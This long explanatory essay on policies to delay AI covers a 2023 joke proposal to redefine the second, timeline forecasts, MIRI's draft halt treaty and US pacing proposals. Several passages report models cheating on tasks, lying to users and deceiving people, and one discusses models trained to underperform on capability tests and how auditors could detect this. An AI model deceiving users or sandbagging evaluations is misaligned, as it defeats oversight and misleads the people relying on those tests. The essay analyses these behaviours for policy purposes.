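# A policy guaranteed to increase AI timelines: what it would have to do, and whether it is feasible

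## The 2023 proposal to redefine the second, and what a real delay requires

An AI timeline is the time from now until AI reaches some stated level, or a forecaster's probability distribution over that date. That level is often transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people who think such AI is dangerous want it to arrive later, so that researchers have more time to learn how to control it and governments have more time to prepare. Their proposals range from an international halt to a deliberately slower pace of development. In July 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, called for holding off superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. It is unclear how much time, if any, such policies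 would gain.

*A policy guaranteed to increase AI timelines* (Korzekwa, 2023) is a deadpan April Fools' Day joke, published on 1 April 2023 by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The group was not mocking the idea of slowing AI. In December 2022 it had published "Let's think about slowing down AI" (AI Impacts, 2022), which lists about eighteen reasons people give for dismissing the idea and argues that they fail. The group's newsletter for early 2023 (AI Impacts, 2023) lists that essay beside a serious piece by Korzekwa on why product safety is a poor model for governing AI. In the joke, Korzekwa complains that existing proposals have merits but none can ensure that AI arrives after 2030, much less after 2060, so he proposes redefining the second.

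### How the redefinition works

The General Conference on Weights and Measures, the intergovernmental body that decides the definitions of the SI units, defines the second as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation that accompanies a particular transition in the caesium-133 atom. Korzekwa jokingly proposes dropping the final zero, so that a second becomes 919,263,177 cycles and lasts a tenth as long as it does now. He mistakenly calls the radiation optical, though this doesn't affect the joke. *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the Redefinition of the Second*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), notes that it is microwave radiation.

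If a year remains 31,557,600 seconds (365.25 days of 86,400 seconds each), the new year lasts 3,155,760 present seconds, or about 36.5 present days, and the new day lasts 2.4 present hours. If transformative AI is four present years away, it is forty new years away. The number of years until AI arrives is the number of caesium cycles until then divided by the number of cycles in a year. The policy cuts the number of cycles in a year to a tenth but leaves the number until AI arrives, about 1.16 × 10¹⁸, unchanged, and the same researchers run the same experiments on the same machines during those cycles. As Korzekwa himself correctly explains, the physical laws that govern atoms also govern computers, AI laboratories and financial markets, and no time standard affects them, so a year with fewer cycles also has less of everything else in it.

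The trick also depends on his unstated assumption that a year is a fixed number of seconds. If a year is instead one trip of the Earth around the Sun, as the calendar assumes, four years stay four, and only the number of seconds in each grows, to 315,576,000. From 1960 to 1967, metrologists defined the second in terms of the year, as 1/31,556,925.9747 of the tropical year 1900, according to *Roadmap towards the redefinition of the second* (Dimarcq, Gertsvolf and colleagues, 2023).

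Metrologists are preparing another change because the best optical clocks have an uncertainty about a hundred times lower than that of the best caesium clocks. The General Conference is due to decide in 2030. BIPM lists continuity with the caesium definition among the requirements for any new one, and Dimarcq and colleagues report that laboratories can already compare optical frequencies with the caesium second to about one part in 10¹⁶, which is good enough to meet that requirement. This kind of redefinition lets laboratories realise the second more precisely while keeping its length the same as nearly as instruments allow. Korzekwa's proposal would instead shorten the second by nine tenths. It would also affect other units, since every SI base unit except the mole depends on the second. If the numerical value of the speed of light stayed the same, the metre would also shrink to a tenth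 of its current length.

### The objections, and what they parody

Korzekwa anticipates several objections and answers each in the tone of a policy brief. The answers are bad in ways that readers of real policy briefs will recognise.

He argues that the change is politically tractable because the world has already moved from the Earth's rotation to its orbit and from its orbit to an atom, and a change that keeps all the significant figures looks modest by comparison. But those earlier changes replaced the method of measurement and kept the length of the second, so they aren't precedents for changing its length. Advocates of real policies make the same mistake when they cite an old treaty or ban that resembles theirs in form but was much easier to agree on. Agreement can also be slow. The responsible committee drew up its first roadmap for redefining the second in 2016, and ten years later,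 according to BIPM's *Draft Resolutions* (2026), scientists had still not agreed whether to base the new definition on one kind of atom or several. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory would notice that change, and a policy that took profitable work away from large companies would be harder to agree on.

Korzekwa next worries that AI laboratories, on noticing that the same research now takes them ten times as many years, might feel a sense of urgency and work harder. He dismisses this because they could hardly speed up tenfold, asking why they would "currently be leaving so much on the table". Real developers do respond to restrictions. A company that cannot buy more chips can have its staff work on better methods, and a company that sees a restriction coming can hurry to finish before it takes effect. Korzekwa is caricaturing the assumption that developers are already working as hard as they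 can and so have no way to compensate. He then finds an effect in the opposite direction, which is that politicians and executives who learn that they will live for hundreds of years may start to take the long-term future seriously. Here he is mocking the habit of cancelling a speculative drawback with a speculative benefit.

The side effects he has in mind are the costs of changing textbooks, clocks, software, calendars and habits. This is the most realistic paragraph of the post, because even tiny changes to timekeeping are expensive. Since 1972 timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to keep atomic clocks in step with the Earth's uneven rotation. They have never had to remove one. The 2026 BIPM drafts put the chance of needing to do so by 2035 at 30 per cent, and estimate that preparing for it would cost industry about as much as preparing for the millennium bug did. Geo News' *World timekeepers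 vote to abolish leap second by 2027* (2026) reported that delegates voted on 15 October 2026 to abandon leap seconds from May 2027. The vote lets clock time drift from the Earth's rotation but does not change the length of the second. The corresponding question for AI policy is what society gives up while it waits, and who bears the loss.

To avoid these costs, Korzekwa suggests making the change in secret, or letting most people carry on with the old "unofficial" second. Either way, the official figure would improve without anyone doing anything differently. Real rules can fail in the same way whenever they refer to a quantity that the regulated party can count differently. If a law limited the computation in a single training run, for example, a developer might split one run into two. Outsiders also cannot check compliance with a secret rule.

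### Delay, and the things that produce progress

People who want later AI want delay, which is the physical time by which a policy postpones a stated capability, compared with what would have happened without the policy. Korzekwa's redefinition produces none. Forecasters also lengthen timelines without delaying anything whenever they revise a date outwards. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* identified errors in the press coverage of its new forecasts. One article on its list, from the *Guardian*, had a headline in which a leading AI expert "delays timeline" for the possible destruction of humanity, although the forecasters had only published a new model.

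To delay a capability, a policy has to act on what produces it. The most tangible input is compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Another input is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Forecasters call the combined effect of the two effective compute. If a company doubles its training compute while its researchers halve the compute needed for a given result, the effect is the same as using four times the compute with the old methods. Effective compute could therefore keep growing under a rule that froze the number of chips, because methods could still improve.

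AI systems have begun to do some of the research that produces better methods. The milestone that matters most to the AI Futures Project is therefore the Automated Coder, an AI that can fully automate software engineering at an AI company. The group's test is whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Takeoff is the period from that point to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts believe AI-driven improvements in AI development will lead to an explosion of capabilities. If they are right, takeoff could be short. A policy that delays the Automated Coder might not lengthen the takeoff that follows, and vice versa.

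### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Forecasters disagree by decades. At the early end, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August 2026 the group reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly since then.

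The August update includes a simple model based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that it will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The weak point is the starting figure. A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thinks is too low. An April survey of Anthropic's own staff gave an average of 4, which the forecasters suspect is too high. If the other two numbers stay the same, a starting uplift of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on company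 revenue and on the length of task that AI can complete, give similar dates. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, is less sure, and puts the chance of an Automated Coder at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

At the late end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction). Both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. They also use a demanding standard, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from forecasting different milestones. Some of the rest may be error, because the institute itself has observed that recent benchmark results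 suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts as a whole to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

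This makes it hard to show that a policy has worked. Delay is the difference between the date on which AI arrives and the date on which it would have arrived otherwise, and nobody observes the second date. If an Automated Coder appeared in 2033 under some restriction, a forecaster who had expected it in 2028 would conclude that the restriction caused a five-year delay, while one who had expected it in 2040 would conclude that it caused none. Since August, the AI Futures Project has removed one ambiguity by forecasting what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which makes its forecasts usable as a baseline. Forecasts that already allow for a possible slowdown would need that allowance removed first.

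### What "guaranteed" could mean

Korzekwa's policy is guaranteed by definition to increase AI timelines. It makes the word "year" mean a shorter time, so the number of years goes up. This would happen whatever the facts about AI were, so the guarantee is worthless to anyone who cares about AI.

A guarantee worth having would hold in every plausible future. The policy would delay AI whether progress depended mainly on chips or mainly on ideas, whether or not rival countries cooperated, and whether the technology was three years away or twenty. People in AI policy sometimes apply a similar test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025) that he expected powerful AI soon, but had so far advocated only measures that are useful on both short and long timelines. He was worried about policies that help only if AI comes quickly. His test is for usefulness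 rather than delay, but both tests depend on which futures are counted as plausible. For example, someone who thinks a secret state programme is plausible will reject a guarantee that doesn't cover one.

Most serious arguments for delay claim something weaker, namely that a policy would postpone AI on average. Take a policy with a 60 per cent chance of five years' delay, a 30 per cent chance of no effect and a 10 per cent chance of bringing AI forward by one year. (The last outcome is not fanciful. Companies might stockpile chips during a restriction and put them all to use when it ends.) The average is

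0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.9 years.

That is a good deal of time, and a person who wanted delay could sensibly support the policy. But in four cases out of ten it produces no delay or brings AI a year closer, so it doesn't guarantee even a short delay. The policy is a good bet, and an advocate who calls it certain to work is overstating the case. Korzekwa's opening complaint could lead readers to make the opposite mistake and reject a policy because it offers no guarantee. Perhaps no existing proposal can ensure that AI arrives after 2030, but some could still be worth adopting.

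### Six conditions for a real policy

To delay AI in every plausible future, a policy has to block the ways a delay can fail to happen or to last. It also has to be worth having. These requirements give six conditions.

1. It restrains every input that drives progress. Developers who run short of one input will lean on the others, so a limit on compute has to reckon with better algorithms and with AI systems that do research, unless its supporters can show that neither gets far without more compute.

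2. Nothing undoes its effect later. Suppose that a pause lasts two years, and that when it ends developers use the chips and ideas they have saved up to recover eighteen months of lost ground. The delay is then six months, whatever the law said.

3. It covers every capable developer. Whoever gets there first sets the date. If the leading company stops for five years while a rival one year behind carries on at its old pace, the world gains about one year. The redefined second passes this test perfectly, since it applies to everyone on Earth and asks nothing of them.

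4. Outsiders can check compliance and enforce it. A developer who suspects that others are cheating has a reason to cheat too, so doubt alone can unravel an agreement that everybody would have preferred to keep.

5. Governments or companies adopt it in time, and keep to it. The redefinition of the second will have taken fourteen years from first roadmap to decision, if the 2030 date holds. On Kokotajlo's median, a policy that started today and moved at that pace would come into force more than a decade after the Automated Coder.

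6. The time gained is worth its cost. A policy could meet the other five conditions and still be a bad idea, because delay also postpones whatever good AI would do, and because time has little value to people who do not use it to prepare. Korzekwa's forty years would contain exactly as much safety research as the four they replaced.

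## The case for halting frontier AI by international agreement

In theory, a treaty that halted frontier AI in every country would come closer to meeting these conditions than any other policy. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began with technical research on AI safety and turned mainly to policy in 2023. It contains fifteen treaty articles with a commentary on each. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary, while people keep using existing AI.

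### Why its supporters think anything less would fail

Their argument starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend it to have. An automated training process shapes a modern AI's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one into them. Scher and colleagues point out that developers are still failing at much easier tasks. Users can trick frontier models into producing material that the developers tried to block, and models sometimes cheat on their assigned tasks or lie to users. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when an AI is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. This last claim is central to the argument because engineers normally make a technology safe by learning from its failures,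 which they could not do if the first serious failure killed everyone.

A reader can accept the argument without being as pessimistic as MIRI. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. They note that societies impose strict safeguards against nuclear power accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But nuclear regulators can study reactor designs and decades of operating records, whereas the figure for AI is only a summary of opinion and could be far too high or too low.

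No one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so no one can say in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but since that can't be predicted, they limit the computing power used in training instead. They set the limit low because governments can raise it later, and the world would lose only some benefits in the meantime. A limit that is too high may lead to a catastrophe that leaves no chance to correct it.

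They also want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, because an AI that could find better training methods would make up for limits on hardware. Once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to police how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is much more intrusive.

Some people at AI companies hope to use early human-level AI to solve alignment. If that worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI capable enough to solve alignment might be too capable to trust. They admit that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but consider relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

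*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier research agenda from the same MIRI team, compares a halt with three alternatives. The United States could race to build advanced AI and control it worldwide, private companies could carry on much as they do now, or countries could hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The team rates each course for loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and lasting bad government. In its judgement, every course except the halt is high-risk on at least one of these counts. The team concedes that a halt is hard to implement and is "not a complete strategy". More modestly, it asks for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let governments stop AI development if they ever decided to. Someone who doubts that a halt is necessary could still want that option.

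*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on the grounds that accepting that AI might kill everyone does not settle what to do about it. A case for a treaty must also show that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now, and the book argues for these claims far less fully than for the danger. The MIRI draft does more to defend both claims, but it deals with most rival plans in a paragraph or two and leaves the full case that alignment is hard to other works. It offers little to persuade a reader who thinks that companies will probably solve alignment as they go along.

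### What the draft would forbid

An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Other countries would join under pressure from the two powers and in return for continued access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues want every country covered because they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

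The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first show the technical body its code and data, and may use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

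These limits are low by the standards of 2025. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have covered all three. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold as of mid-2025. People could keep using those models, partly because developers have already published the weights of many of them and cannot take them back. But nobody could give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

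The paper calculates that a data centre with 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Sixteen H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would need two years, though they could reach 10²² in about a week. The draft therefore lets people keep clusters of up to sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This avoids arguments about a developer's intent, but it makes the rule depend heavily on the numerical limits, which the authors call their best guesses.

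### How a fixed cap weakens

Because methods keep improving, a cap on training compute does not hold capability still. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Other estimates differ, but this one is enough to show the problem. If developers may use C FLOP, then after t years a run at the limit is worth

C × 3ᵗ

in today's FLOP. After five years the multiplier is 3⁵ = 243, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. That is about eighty times the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3.

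The same progress makes small clusters more dangerous. The last column of this table shows how long sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would take to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run done with today's methods.

| Years after the cap takes effect | Worth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, in today's FLOP | Time for sixteen H100s to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
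| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |

After a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, would produce as capable a model as a run that the treaty bans today. To keep capability constant, governments would have to cut the limit to a third each year, from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. They would also have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster at the same rate, which would bring it down to a single H100 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

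Progress is also uneven. By the estimate they use, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of average progress. Another jump of that size could make the limits far too loose before anyone could change them. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits would hardly matter.

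The calculation assumes that research continues at its old pace under the cap. It could slow down, because researchers test new methods by training models and the cap rules out large tests. But even much slower progress adds up over a long halt. If methods improved by only 20 per cent a year, a training run at the cap would be 2.5 times as effective after five years and 38 times as effective after twenty.

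### The ban on research

This is why the draft restricts research as well as compute. It covers research on better methods of training general-purpose AI and on ways of splitting a training run among many small sites. It also covers research on making and designing AI chips, because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less power and is easier to hide. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, publishing or teaching banned research. Researchers could still apply AI to particular problems, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as the work did not make AI more capable in general.

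Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they take no pleasure in proposing it. They propose it because a cap without a research ban forces governments to monitor ever smaller computers. The arithmetic above supports this argument, and I find no easy answer to it in the alternatives they discuss.

Scher and colleagues offer several precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant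 DNA. The United States also treated cryptography as a munition until 1996, but strong cryptography spread around the world anyway. Scher and colleagues warn that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

One objection is that too many people may be capable of advancing AI for governments to monitor them all. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions more understand the basics. The ban could work if progress depends on a small elite with huge computers, but probably not if a few people with ordinary hardware could find a different route to advanced AI. The authors concede that such a group would be hard to detect.

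The ban might also hinder the safety research that the halt is meant to allow time for. To make models do what people want, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. The method also made chatbots much more useful. Under the draft, officials would have to decide whether the next such method was alignment research or forbidden progress. If they were strict, alignment research could slow down, and the halt would have to last longer.

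### What the authors concede, and what 2026 has changed

Scher and colleagues admitted that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create powers that governments could abuse. They believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it when the paper was written, but warned that later advances could weaken it. They also said the political will to implement it did not exist.

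The warning about later advances has become more pressing. At threefold progress a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ when the draft appeared. Negotiators who wanted the same protection would have to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would be easy because it only means changing a number.

AI that helps with AI research is a harder problem. The draft lets people run existing models because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that those models could bring superintelligence much closer. That is less clear now that AI speeds up software engineers, though estimates of the effect vary widely. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. An executive's warning is weak evidence, but it describes the situation that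 Scher and colleagues wanted to address before it arose.

If existing models can do banned research, watching a few thousand researchers and blocking large training runs is no longer enough. Inspectors would also need to know what people were asking permitted models to do. Limits on experiments would still help, since a model doing research has to test its ideas too. But a treaty signed in 2027 might have to restrict the ordinary use of AI that the 2025 draft was designed to protect.

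Political will is still lacking, though perhaps a little less than before. In September, Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that bills in the United States and Britain sought to ban superintelligence. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed their calls but asked for practical solutions. None of this commits the United States or China to anything, and a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

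Many critics think that no government would ever agree to stop, because each would gain by racing while its rival paused. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that this depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1. A simplified case shows how the reasoning works. Suppose that a country's rival has paused, and that the country is certain to win if it races and certain to lose if it also pauses. If losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs C, racing is worth on average

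0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C.

This is negative when C is greater than about 5.7, so a country that considers a catastrophe at least six times as bad as victory is good should pause too. If it puts the risk at 5 per cent, the catastrophe must be more than 19 times as bad. Human extinction might easily pass either test, but only for leaders who believe the risk is real. The full model also includes uncertainty about who would win, and in some versions two evenly matched countries race even though both expect it to end badly. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

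### How long a halt should last, and what should end it

Advocates of a halt disagree about when it should end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious, internationally monitored AI project. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last decades in case alignment proves very hard. These conditions appear in their explanation but not in the treaty articles, which give the agreement unlimited duration. Relaxing it would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in force after the other had decided that AI was safe.

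The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Without that public support, the ban would remain even if scientists were satisfied. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64 per cent of Americans polled by the institute thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

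A bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and suspend advanced AI work until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. The AI Futures Project instead calls for holding off superintelligence until 2040. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, is more concerned with when a ban starts. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot.

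Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the problem of ending a halt in most detail. None of the weapons and environmental treaties he reviewed specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. A fixed end date is easy to check but does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Evidence of progress in safety is more relevant, but it is harder to judge, and companies that want the halt to end will try to pass whatever test governments choose. As an example, he describes 3,000 hours of testing in which no tester got an AI system to produce harmful output on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

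Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could leave if extraordinary events justified it, after giving four months' notice. The notice period is four months because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in about that time. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, and the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips before leaving.

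These rules would matter most if the United States and China still disagreed about the danger after five years. Under the MIRI draft the halt would continue, while under Finke's plan it would end unless they agreed to extend it. Finke's plan is easier for a government to accept, since it risks only a few years of lost progress if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. But his example limits only compute, and he acknowledges that AI would keep improving under it. If methods improved threefold a year, after five years developers could do 243 times as much with the same compute, and the halt could expire without any agreement on how to make the resulting AI safe.

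## The case for slowing frontier AI without stopping it

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July by employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now or specify how fast would be too fast. The employees want to be able to slow development later if necessary.

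The 1,386 signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. They argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. In a comment beneath the letter, Sutskever adds that the effort has to be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

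Someone could sign this while believing nobody will ever need to slow down. The long list of names is therefore good evidence that insiders take the danger seriously, but weak evidence that they support any particular policy. The following months brought several more specific proposals for pacing (deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible).

### When extra time is worth most

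In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat, deceive and attack computer systems, so researchers can now observe the behaviour they need to prevent. He believes companies could greatly reduce the danger by working on alignment for one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability.

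Time may also be worth more later because AI can do some of the safety work. On Kokotajlo's median estimates, coding uplift will be ten times as high when the Automated Coder arrives as it is today. If safety research sped up by the same factor, a month of delay then would allow as much work as ten months now. It will probably speed up less, because much of it consists of deciding what to test and what the results mean. But even a much smaller speedup could favour a late slowdown.

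The MIRI team objects that an AI capable enough to solve alignment might be too capable to trust. This is a serious problem for plans to use AI for alignment research, but a less serious one for Amodei's argument about studying current models, because researchers can still learn from an untrustworthy model. The case for waiting until AI is more capable is therefore strongest for models that misbehave often enough for researchers to learn from them but are still too weak to do irreparable harm.

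Pacing also requires fewer sacrifices than a halt. New capabilities would keep arriving under most pacing schemes, and governments would not have to ban people from publishing or teaching research. Today's products would stay in use either way, since the MIRI treaty would allow them too. For someone who expects AI to cure diseases, pacing would delay those cures somewhat, but a treaty might delay them by decades.

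### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week after the letter appeared, sets out four tentative proposals that the US government could impose on its own companies. They range from a crude rule that needs almost no preparation to a subtle one that needs a lot.

The crude rule is a temporary pause, in which the government would require each company to use all its compute for inference for outside customers or leave it idle. Companies could keep selling their existing models but would have no compute to train better ones. Inspection would be fairly simple, because any large computation that didn't serve a customer would break the rule.

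A company that expected such a pause could generate training data in advance and use it afterwards. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, so each chip would do more when training resumed. The pause would also stop any safety research that needs the company's compute. The AI Futures Project therefore regards it as a stopgap until the government can put a better rule in place.

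Under another option, a company would devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable.

Companies could try to cheat on the customer share. For example, a nominal customer could use the model to generate training data and sell that data back to the company. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. The group thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice to enforce these rules if the penalties were harsh enough, but it would prefer auditors who work inside the companies with extensive access.

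The safety share is harder to police, because safety research is as hard to separate from capability research here as under the MIRI research ban, and a company knows much more about its own experiments than a regulator does. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then be paying for research that benefits its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, and would not have to judge its purpose.

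A company won't test its most advanced methods if it must publish them, so its safety research may concern models unlike the ones it builds. The proposal lets auditors approve exceptions, for example for code that would reveal a model's design, as long as the company still publishes any advance in capabilities. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent, which would do little harm if companies wasted it, and raising it towards 25 per cent once the arrangement works.

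How much these shares slow progress depends on research elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when research compute rises by one per cent. Suppose that a company now spends half its compute on capability research and that the elasticity is one half. The rule leaves 5 per cent, and the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research will advance capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent would. The effective share therefore falls from 50 per cent to 10, and research runs at

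(0.10 ÷ 0.50)^0.5 ≈ 0.45

of full speed. A takeoff that would have lasted 18 months lasts about 40. If the safety research did nothing for capabilities, the speed would be 32 per cent and takeoff would last about 57 months. Capability advances from safety work would thus use up nearly a year and a half of the possible delay, which is why the details of the publication rule matter so much.

A limit set as a share of compute rises as the company's total compute grows. If the total doubled every year, then after about two years and four months a tenth of it would equal the half that the company uses for capability research today. Progress would still be slower than without the rule, but it could be fast in absolute terms.

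Fixed shares also add most of their time too early. Suppose that at full speed an early stage of takeoff takes twelve months and the last stage takes two. At 45 per cent of full speed, the early stage gains about fifteen months and the last stage only two and a half. Extra time would be more useful in the last stage, which is the most dangerous and has the most capable AI to help with safety.

For this reason the group wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares as capabilities rise. It suggests using a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and adding some private tests. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests. Auditors could check for this by training a copy of the model on the tested tasks to see whether its score jumps, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs that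 it trained the model to do badly.

**Only older models for AI research.** Another option restricts which models can do AI research, rather than the amount of compute. A company could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is meant to weaken the feedback loop in which each model helps build its successor.

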